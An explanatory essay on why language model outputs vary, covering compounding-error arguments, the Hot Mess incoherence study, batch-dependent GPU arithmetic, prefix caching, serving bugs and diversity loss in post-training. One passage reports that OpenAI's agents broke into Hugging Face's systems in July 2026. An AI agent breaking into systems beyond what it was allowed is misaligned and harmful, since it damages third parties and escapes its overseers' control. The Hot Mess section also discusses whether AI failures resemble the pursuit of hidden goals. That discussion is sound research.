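If a model's next-token probabilities were exactly right, it would produce each text as often as if it had drawn the whole text at once, so drift can only come from errors in those probabilities.

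Such errors do add up. If the model's distribution differs from the true one by a KL divergence of only 0.01 bits per token, the difference comes to 10 bits over 1,000 tokens. A typical text by the model is then about 1,000 times more probable under the model than under the source it imitates. This makes a long text easy to recognise as a model's work, but it doesn't make the text wrong. LeCun's argument depends on the much stronger claim that the text drifts away from correct answers, not just from typical ones.

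According to Miranda, that claim assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. He called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), and the version of the slide in LeCun (2025) adds the words "assuming independence of errors".

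The chance that a long text is free of errors depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong, but wrong tokens come in runs of 20, because a model that gets a date wrong also gets everything that depends on the date wrong. A 1,000-token text still has an average of 10 wrong tokens, but only half a run. About 61% of such texts contain no errors, compared with 0.004% if the errors are independent.

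However, the formula doesn't require errors to be independent. It only requires that the chance of a *first* error stays at $e$ for every token, given that everything so far is correct. That chance may well fall as a text goes on, because the subject, the names and the line of argument are already settled. If it starts at 1% and halves after every 100 tokens, the chance of a correct text levels off at about 13%, however long the text gets.

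The assumption that no error can be undone is the most doubtful. A model that is working through a problem often writes down a wrong intermediate result, notices it and corrects it. Miranda describes this as a system with two states, on track and off track, that can move in both directions. Suppose the chance of going off track is 1% per token, and the chance of getting back on track is 10%. In the long run the model is on track for

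$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

of the time. After 1,000 tokens the chance that it is on track is still 91%.

A defender of the formula could say that a mistake the model later corrects never left the tree of correct answers, so $e$ counts only mistakes that can't be corrected. But nobody has measured how often those happen, and there's no reason to think the rate is anywhere near 1%.

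How much a correction helps also depends on whether the mistake has already had an effect. A mistake halfway through a long piece of reasoning does no harm if the model fixes it and the user only reads the last line. But if the model has already sent an email or deleted a file, it may be too late to fix the mistake. Miranda proposes testing whether the formula or the two-state system better fits the results of models that work with a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, but doesn't report any results.

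### Key tokens and ordinary tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens are equally risky. Most tokens are nearly determined by grammar and by the text just before them. A few, which they call key tokens, depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world: a factual claim, a "not", or the word that decides whom a pronoun refers to. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, they estimate

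$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the much lower rate on the others.

Suppose a 1,000-token text has 50 key tokens with a 1% error rate and 950 ordinary tokens with a 0.001% error rate. The key tokens are all correct with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%, and the ordinary ones with probability $0.99999^{950}$, or 99.1%. The whole text is therefore correct about 60% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate.

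This comparison overstates the advantage of the two-rate model, because the average error rate has also dropped, from 1% to 0.051%. LeCun's formula with $e$ at 0.051% also gives 60% for 1,000 tokens, so splitting the tokens into two kinds makes almost no difference by itself. How the number of key tokens grows as the text gets longer does make a difference. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it grows more slowly than the text, and they consider several patterns of growth. The next table shows the results for these patterns, with the same error rates and 50 key tokens in the first 1,000.

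| Growth in the number of key tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens | Correct at 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5% of the text | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of the length | 19% | 0.2% |
| With the logarithm of the length | 46% | 16% |
| Stops at 50 | 55% | 22% |

The chance keeps falling even in the last row, because 100,000 ordinary tokens with an error rate of 0.001% contain one error on average. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that rate to approach zero as the context grows. If it does, the last row stays at about 60%.

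The evidence for slow growth is thin. The paper relies on other researchers' measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend heavily on distant context, but a fixed share is the pattern in the first row of the table, where the decay is still exponential. The paper also argues that a book has only so many critical decisions, and cites a method that compresses 99% of a model's context with an accuracy loss of under 1.5%. Both points make slow growth plausible for some tasks. But the paper acknowledges that its framework is a synthesis of other people's results, and that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one test.

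Arbuzov and colleagues also cite the benefits of voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer wins. Voting raises accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 points. They say that errors that compound uniformly can't explain this, since more samples would only produce more failures. But if 37% of the answers are correct and the other 63% are scattered over dozens of wrong numbers, the correct answer still wins the vote. The improvement shows that different runs go wrong in different ways, which is just as compatible with LeCun's formula. Voting does little when the model lacks a fact, because then every run tends to make the same mistake.

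### When the decay remains

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives conditions under which long outputs must get worse. The derivation starts with a distance between the model's output and a target answer, and a tolerance within which the output is acceptable. For code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. For prose, it could be a difference in meaning, so that a paraphrase of the target has a distance of zero.

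Suppose that at every step, as long as the output is acceptable so far, the next token has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of pushing it past the tolerance. Then the chance of an acceptable output of $L$ tokens is at most

$$\exp(-\varepsilon L)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 37%. This version of LeCun's argument is more robust because it doesn't require errors to be independent. Majumdar also multiplies the bound by a factor between 0 and 1, because small errors use up some of the tolerance, leaving less for later ones.

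How quickly that factor shrinks depends on the kind of text. Majumdar measures how much knowing one token helps predict another when all the other tokens are known. In a program, most of these links are between neighbours, such as a bracket and its partner, with a few long ones where a variable reappears. In a poem, a word may depend on a rhyme, a metaphor or a mood from anywhere in the text. An error mostly affects nearby tokens if the links are mostly local, but Majumdar proves that the extra loss grows exponentially with length if all the tokens depend on one another.

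The contrast is less sharp than it sounds because, for text with local links, the result only sets an upper limit on how fast the extra loss can grow, and that limit is itself exponential. Majumdar's illustration applies a simpler measure of the links to answers from five public tests. Code and mathematics show the local pattern, and news summaries and stories show the spread-out one, but the measurements cover only 32 tokens, which is too short to show much about drift.

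The proofs also assume that later tokens never bring an output closer to the target, so a model can't correct itself. Majumdar relaxes this assumption by adding an outside checker that inspects the text and repairs any deviation. The checker can only reduce the extra loss, and it works best when someone can judge correctness from what the model has written so far. For example, a compiler can reject a line of code immediately, but a reader can't tell from half a poem whether the last stanza will work. This would explain why software that forces a model to follow a grammar helps with code and database queries but not with stories.

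The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Arbuzov and colleagues expect reliability to level off if no critical decisions remain. Majumdar shows that it can't level off while each new token has some minimum risk of ruining the answer and nothing repairs the damage.

### Long tasks in 2026

Coding agents, which are language models that run commands and edit files by themselves, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Suppose such a task takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and code, and the agent succeeds half the time. LeCun's formula then implies at most one fatal error per 144,000 tokens. The two-rate model gives an equally odd result. If the error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero on all others, a 50% success rate allows for only 69 key tokens, but a day of programming surely involves more than 69 decisions that matter.

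Agents most likely succeed at long coding tasks because they can repair their mistakes. They make plenty along the way, but compiler errors and failed tests expose many of them, and the agent tries again. This fits Majumdar's result about checkers and Miranda's two-state system. Success at long coding tasks is therefore weak evidence about long tasks that lack such checks, such as writing an adviser's report or a historical essay, where a mistaken premise on page two can still be there on page twenty. Majumdar notes that it's an open question whether dividing a task into smaller ones would also slow the decay.

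Agents can also succeed at long chains of actions when nobody wants them to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun blamed poor oversight and leaky test environments, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked. Whether or not he is right, the break-in isn't an example of agents drifting after a few hundred tokens.

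### Consistent errors and scattered ones

LeCun's formula treats an answer as right or wrong, but unpredictability also depends on whether a model fails in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a research programme at Anthropic. The title refers to a theory that more intelligent systems behave less consistently.

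They run a fixed model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the separate answers scatter around that average. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

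Suppose a programming task has ten tests, each scored 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If a test passes with probability $p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $1-p$. The table averages these numbers over the ten tests for three imaginary models.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same two tests in every run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
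| Fails each test 20% of the time, at random | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Fails each test 1% of the time, at random | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 99% |

The first two models fail equally often, but only the first model's failures can be predicted from a single run, because the second model's failures change from run to run.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They used GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (real software problems with tests the repaired program must pass) and a set of multiple-choice questions about AI safety. In most experiments they drew at least 30 answers per question. On the multiple-choice tests they measured error with KL divergence, and two other measures gave similar patterns.

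The clearest pattern was that incoherence was higher for questions that a model reasoned about for longer. On SWE-bench, it was higher for tasks that took more actions. Qwen3 models of different sizes had nearly the same incoherence at any given reasoning length, though the larger ones made fewer errors. When the safety questions were asked without answer options, the answers varied more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

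The effect of model size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed equally consistent or became less so on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Both bias and variance fell as these models got larger, but bias fell much faster. The models seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

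Averaging several answers reduced incoherence. With 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias didn't change. For the second model in the table, averaging 16 runs would reduce the variance from 0.16 to 0.01 and the incoherence from 80% to 20%. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for an agent that acts in the world, which usually can't go back and take the same step 16 times. They explain the effect of length much as LeCun does, with variance building up along a chain of steps unless something corrects it.

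### The dispute over the Hot Mess study

The study drew sharp criticism, much of it about the word "incoherence". Most readers would call a system incoherent if it contradicts itself or can't stick to a plan, but the study's measure doesn't test for either. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer gets the best possible score, 0%, while the best model in the table above scores 99%. For a single pass-or-fail test with pass rate $p$, the measure divides $p(1-p)$ by $1-p$, which leaves $p$, so the incoherence equals the pass rate.

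Critics therefore objected to the conclusion that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A very capable model could have tiny errors, mostly variance, and still do what its developers don't want. They also said that the paper emphasised the experiments in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments larger models were at least about as consistent as smaller ones.

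Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this and apologised for a hasty first version. They now use the term "error-incoherence", and in their revised summary they stress that they are measuring what the errors look like, not how often they occur. They also describe the link with model size as inconsistent. But they defended the underlying idea, saying that a model whose rare bad behaviour changes from run to run is less dangerous than one that keeps pursuing the same bad end. They admit that the measure needs a known correct answer, so it can't detect a hidden goal.

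That reply is reasonable for a single run. It is weaker for a model that runs millions of times a day, because a rare, random failure will still happen daily.

The more important objection to the drift argument is that models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty rather than length might make the errors scatter. Some critics went too far and thought the result trivial because harder questions lead to more mistakes. Incoherence is a ratio, so more mistakes don't automatically raise it. On a pass-or-fail test, a harder task with a lower pass rate has *lower* incoherence.

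Hägele and colleagues also tried to hold difficulty constant. They split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was much more incoherent on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while the average accuracy of the two halves was similar. This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. One critic suggested that a short argument may be able to support only one or two wrong answers to a question while a long argument could support several, so the difference would come from the question. A run may also get long because the model is already unsure, in which case the length wouldn't be the cause of the incoherence.

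To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the length of the output directly. The study comes closest to this in an experiment with reasoning budgets, the settings that let a customer ask for more or less reasoning. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget gives a model more room to correct itself, though the companies don't publish how the budgets work. If extra tokens caused drift by themselves, larger budgets should have made the answers vary more.

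## The case that sampling and serving are to blame

Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 answers to the same question from the same model. The model's parameters didn't change, so the differences between answers must have arisen after training. People who blame sampling and serving think this is true in general. In their view, a trained model is a fixed function that turns text into probabilities, later steps add the run-to-run variation, and engineers can remove it.

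### Randomness that repeats

Computers don't really throw darts at a line. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, they use a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. Suppose the generator produces 0.72 at the end of the dog sentence, which falls in the range for "car" (0.6 to 0.9). Anyone who repeats the run with the same seed gets 0.72 again, and "car" again. In simplified form, Hydari and Iqbal write this as

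$$Y = D(P, R)$$

where $P$ stands for the model's probabilities, $D$ for the decoding rule and $R$ for the state of the generator. If nothing on the right changes, the output $Y$ can't change either. They compare this to a Monte Carlo simulation, which scientists describe as random but can rerun exactly.

Two runs with the same seed therefore give the same output if $P$ is exactly the same in both, and greedy decoding doesn't need a seed. But on a busy server $P$ usually differs between runs, so outputs can differ even at temperature zero. Anthropic warns its customers that this can happen.

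### The order of a sum

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, whose exact sum is 1,012. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1,000. If it adds in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second pair gives 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

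Real chips keep more digits, but they have the same problem. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Work by He and colleagues shows that a language model produces a token without any step whose result depends on which of a graphics chip's (GPU's) many processors finishes first. When they ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time. A popular explanation for varying outputs, that the order of the additions depends on which processor finishes first, is therefore wrong for language models.

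The order changes because servers process many people's requests together, in batches. Kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on a GPU, divide the work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers on a chip with two processors. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between the processors to keep both busy, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in each from left to right, which gives $((a+b)+c)+d$. With the four numbers above, the lone request gets 1,010 and the request in a batch of four gets 1,000.

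Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server as a whole is deterministic, because it gives the same outputs when it processes the same set of requests in the same way. But each user sees only their own request, so the output seems to them to vary for no reason.

### When one token changes

Rounding errors are tiny and usually don't change the output of greedy decoding, because the most likely token stays the most likely. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with probabilities of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". Doing the additions in a different order can make "butter" the more likely token. Later tokens depend on that choice, so one run may go on to describe a sponge cake and the other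 shortbread.

Such a difference can lead an agent to take a different action. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer support agent that receives the same message several times. In one run it asks the customer a question, in another it looks up the account, and in a third it recommends passing the case to a human. Each action brings back different information, which changes what the agent does next. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of commercial models in which repeated runs with supposedly deterministic settings produced a gap between the best and worst scores on a task of 70% in the most extreme case.

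### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. They sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. Two of these runs picked at random would therefore match at most 7.8% of the time.

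All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, after Feynman's date of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. Horace He and colleagues counted the distinct texts but did not report whether any of them contradicted each other on a fact.

They then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 texts were identical, though nobody could have predicted the text from the request alone. Since the model and the request were the same in both conditions, this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation. Sampling is a much larger source of variation, since a thousand sampled texts of that length would almost certainly all be different.

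Rounding can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program usually runs the model to produce attempts, and another recomputes the probabilities of those attempts to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from attempts by a slightly different version of itself. When the lab trained a model on mathematics problems with this mismatch, its rewards collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the lab made the two programs' arithmetic match exactly, or when it kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical correction.

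### The price of identical answers

The fix makes the server slower. In a separate test on a smaller Qwen model, the ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, adopted the new kernels the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown from SGLang's version at about 34%.

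The slowdown can be much greater on large models. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. The kernels can also slow down answers for users who don't need them to be repeatable. In *LLM-42* (2026), researchers added one request that needed a repeatable answer to a batch of ordinary ones. The server had to run the whole batch on the slower kernels, and its output fell by 56%. The researchers suggest this is why developers mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification.

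Zhao and colleagues propose CoRun, a faster method that keeps the ordinary kernels and makes every batch the same size. It processes each new prompt separately, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. The kernels always divide a batch of 256 in the same way, so the order of the additions doesn't change. In one test with 32 requests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The method suits busy servers, because a server with a single user would use most of its computation on dummy tokens.

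The test of CoRun ran 32 prompts alone and then together on each of three models, and the results matched exactly. But each answer was at most eight tokens long, and the Feynman texts didn't diverge until the 103rd token. The mathematical proof that the outputs must match is therefore better evidence. It covers only identical hardware, software and number formats, so moving a model to a new chip may still change its answers.

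### Leftovers from earlier requests

A server with a single user can also give varying answers. To save time, most serving software stores its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuses it when the next message arrives. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse, called prefix caching, on 80 multi-step tasks in which a model used software tools, with greedy decoding, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability in all ten set-ups.

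With caching on, the model often took a different path, because reusing stored results also changes the order of the additions. With the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B stored as 16-bit numbers, the path differed from the one without caching in 37.4% of the tasks. With 4-bit numbers, which many people use to fit a model onto their own computer, it differed in 82.5%. Near-ties between tokens were only about 1.2 times as common in the compressed models. Most of the increase came from larger numerical differences between stored and recomputed results.

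On school mathematics problems, caching turned some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones, with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so a company that checks only average scores would miss these changes.

When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs also repeated exactly. So the server was deterministic, but its output depended on the state of the cache as well as the request. *Vosti* (2026) concludes that engineers have to make the whole serving system repeatable, since repeatable arithmetic doesn't help if the software around it passes in different inputs.

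### Where rounding can make a difference

Rounding affects some words much more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied at every position until the answers first diverged. The study ran four open models, each with about 8 to 12 billion parameters, on three kinds of Nvidia chip and one from Huawei. Each model answered ten exam questions 50 times while the chip also processed between 1 and 15 other questions.

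About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The changes were significant for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1. The pattern was nearly the same for all four models and all four chips. Variation increased with batch size.

The explanation lies in how a model produces probabilities. It first gives every token a score $z$, and a formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Fu and colleagues found that rounding disturbs the scores by about the same amount everywhere. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

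$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

and a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the scores changes $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. This is largest when $p$ is one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The table shows what happens when rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
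| 80% | 81.6% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 99.91% | 0.01 |

The spread of probabilities a model learns in training determines how much hardware noise matters. After "The capital of Scotland is", neither rounding nor a random draw is likely to change a good model's next word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models with more probabilities near 0 or 1 are less affected by the noise, as are models that give shorter answers. This weakens the claim that serving alone is to blame. Batching explains why two runs differed, but only where the model gave its top words nearly equal probabilities, and those probabilities came from training.

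A middling probability isn't enough to change what greedy decoding picks, though. In the dog sentence, "cat" is twice as likely as "car", so their scores differ by 0.69, and a disturbance of 0.1 can't reverse their order. In the recipe, the scores of "eggs" and "butter" differ by only 0.002, so a disturbance of that size could reverse them.

Fu and colleagues expect the noise to have a substantial effect on sampled text, but that seems right only for people who want to replay a run. If rounding raises the probability of "cat" from 60% to 62.4%, a run with the same seed picks a different word only when the random number lands in the 2.4 points between. That will probably happen somewhere in a long answer. But someone who samples without a seed already gets different words most of the time and would not notice the extra 2.4 points.

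The study covered small models on single chips and used only exam questions in English. Leading models run across many chips, which adds further sums whose order can change.

### What else changes after release

A commercial assistant's output also depends on what the company puts around the model. The text that reaches the model can include a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), notes from earlier conversations, search results and a list of available tools. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if any of these has changed, the user hasn't repeated the same request. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent a web page from changing or a database from timing out. Companies can also change a product's output without retraining the model, as OpenAI did when it instructed its coding tool not to mention goblins.

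Companies also replace or adjust models while keeping the same name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warned programmers in 2024 that identical requests could give slightly different results over time. It offered them a seed setting and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps track changes on OpenAI's side, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs.

Serving faults can make a model look erratic too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why users of Claude complained about worse answers in August and early September of that year. The company found three separate bugs:

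- Its software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent back there with the next one.
- A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that had no business in the text, so a few people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
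- A shortcut for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the likeliest token altogether. In the dog sentence, "cat" would vanish from the list although the model still rated it highest.

The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had debugging tools turned on. Anthropic responded by switching to an exact method of finding the top tokens, accepting a small loss of speed. Its tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company wrote that the complaints "looked like random, inconsistent degradation".

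Six weeks of complaints about Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026 had a similar explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes each reached a different group of users on a different schedule, while the model's parameters stayed the same. These cases support the view that a fixed model can seem unpredictable because of the system around it. They also show that removing such causes can take weeks of engineering, even for the company that runs the servers.

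### Who can still change the settings

Users mostly can't turn off sampling on the leading commercial models, although they should be able to if it is the main source of run-to-run variation. Anthropic's limits on temperature and top-p still apply to its newest models, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The guide also tells programmers to leave out top-k, a related setting that limits the choice to a fixed number of tokens, and it doesn't list a seed setting.

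OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons before answering. Programmers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can never use these settings with those models, but they can still turn it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The same guide tells programmers to remove requests for token probabilities when reasoning is on. Without those probabilities, they can't use a helpful method suggested by Fu and colleagues, who think a single run could be enough to estimate how unstable an answer is, by counting the tokens that had middling probabilities. People who run open models on their own computers can still use this method, and can also fix the seed, the batch size and the caching.

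### Is the variation worth keeping?

In a paper subtitled "deterministic inference kills", Joshi and colleagues argue that removing the variation is a mistake. They say a language model's abilities lie in its whole distribution of answers, so a single fixed answer hides both what it can do and how it can fail. They distinguish three goals: bitwise determinism (identical output every time), distributional reproducibility (the frequencies of different answers stay the same), and semantic stability (the meaning stays the same even if the words vary). They want developers to aim for the last two and keep bitwise determinism for jobs such as debugging.

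To support this, they tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of language understanding. They also rewrote the test questions without changing the correct answers. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling, and they used the most common of the ten sampled answers. They then divided the accuracy on the rewritten questions by the accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding. Most of the other models also had a higher ratio with sampling.

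The experiment compares ten answers with one, so the advantage may come from voting. It doesn't show that a single sampled answer is better than a greedy one. It is also weak evidence against the Thinking Machines fix, which makes the arithmetic repeatable and doesn't require greedy decoding. On a deterministic server, a user can draw ten answers with ten different seeds, take a vote, and get the same ten answers later by reusing the seeds. CoRun's tests used sampling at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate randomness in sampling from accidental hardware noise, and nearly all the benefits they describe come from the deliberate randomness.

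Their argument about safety testing is much better. The model from the earlier example, which states a dangerous dose in 1% of samples, never states it under greedy decoding, so a tester who relied on greedy decoding would find nothing wrong. Ten samples have about a 10% chance of including the dangerous dose, and 300 have a 95% chance. If the finished product uses sampling, as it must when the model's temperature is fixed at 1, the test must too. A product that used greedy decoding would avoid giving the dangerous dose, provided rounding never made that dose the top choice.

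Repeated sampling can only find variety the model still has, and no temperature setting can restore what later training has removed. If training has raised the probability of "cat" to 99.9%, ten draws at temperature 1 will all be "cat" 99% of the time.

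## The case that later training decides how much outputs vary

Base models seldom assign 99.9% probability to one answer to an open question, but assistants often do, because developers have trained them further. Some researchers therefore think that pretraining gives a model a wide range of possible outputs, and that later training determines how much of that range users see. Later training can also give a model habits that nobody planned.

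### One base model, three routes

Testing this view takes copies of one model from every stage of its training, and most companies release only the final version. The Olmo 3 models are an exception, because their developers also publish the versions in between. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 of these versions, each with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model itself, and the developers made the other 12 from it by three routes:

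- The Think route leads to a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Its developers trained it on about 2.3 million example answers from two other reasoning models, then on about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on rewards for answers that a program can check.
- The Instruct route leads to an assistant that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but the 2.2 million example answers come from a broader mix of sources, including several versions of GPT.
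- The RL-Zero route skips the first two stages and applies rewards straight to the base model. There are six of these versions, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The stage that trains on pairs of answers uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which moves the model towards the better answer in each pair without a separate reward model.

Karouzos and colleagues gave every version the same 15 tasks, including summarising news, writing programs, solving mathematics problems, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Most tasks had 500 prompts. Each model answered each prompt 16 times, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For the Think models, the analysis covered only the final answers, not the reasoning.

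### How to measure variety in meaning

Nearly all sampled texts of any length differ in wording, so counting different texts would reveal little. The study's main measure is semantic diversity, which concerns meaning. A small separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Semantic diversity is then

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

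where $K$ is the number of answers and $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. The cosine is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated, so $D$ is one minus the average similarity over all pairs. With 16 answers there are 120 pairs. A $D$ of 0 means that all the answers mean the same thing. The base model averaged 0.32, well below 1, because 16 answers to one question usually share a subject.

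The study also reports the effective number of different answers, calculated from the same similarities. If eight of the 16 answers recommend one novel in identical words and the other eight recommend an unrelated novel, also in identical words, the effective number is 2. It is 1 if all 16 are identical and 16 if no two have anything in common.

### Where the variety went

The next table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

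| Route | Example answers | Pairs of answers | Rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7% | 93% |

The average effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the Think model ended at 1.3, so its 16 answers amounted to little more than one distinct answer.

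Variety of wording did not fall in the same way, and on open-ended tasks it rose. On the story-writing task, a score for distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the effective number of stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The Think model would therefore word its stories differently each time, but the stories themselves would be fairly similar.

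The largest loss of variety came from training on example answers. This training uses the same objective as pretraining, and under that objective the best predictor matches the spread of its training text. Web text from millions of writers varies widely, while the 2.3 million example answers from two related models vary little. The same objective can therefore make a model's outputs more or less varied, depending on the text.

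Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Instruct model lost less variety at this stage because its examples came from more sources. It then lost more during DPO, probably because it had more left.

### More right answers, and fewer kinds of them

Later training also made the models much better. On GSM8K, the base model's first answer was right 56% of the time, compared with 80% for the finished Instruct model and 93% for the finished Think model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit, accuracy rose from 45% to about 80% for both finished models. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the finished models' stories above the base model's in over 97% of comparisons.

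The base model already had much of this ability. It got at least one of 16 answers right on 95% of the GSM8K questions, about the same share as the finished models. Later training made it give the right answer far more reliably.

This complicates the diversity figures, because a model that is wrong 44% of the time gets some of its variety from mistakes, which aren't worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among the correct answers alone. If later training had only removed mistakes, that diversity would have stayed the same. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on four tasks, two of which, MBPP and HumanEval, are sets of short programming problems. The last column divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

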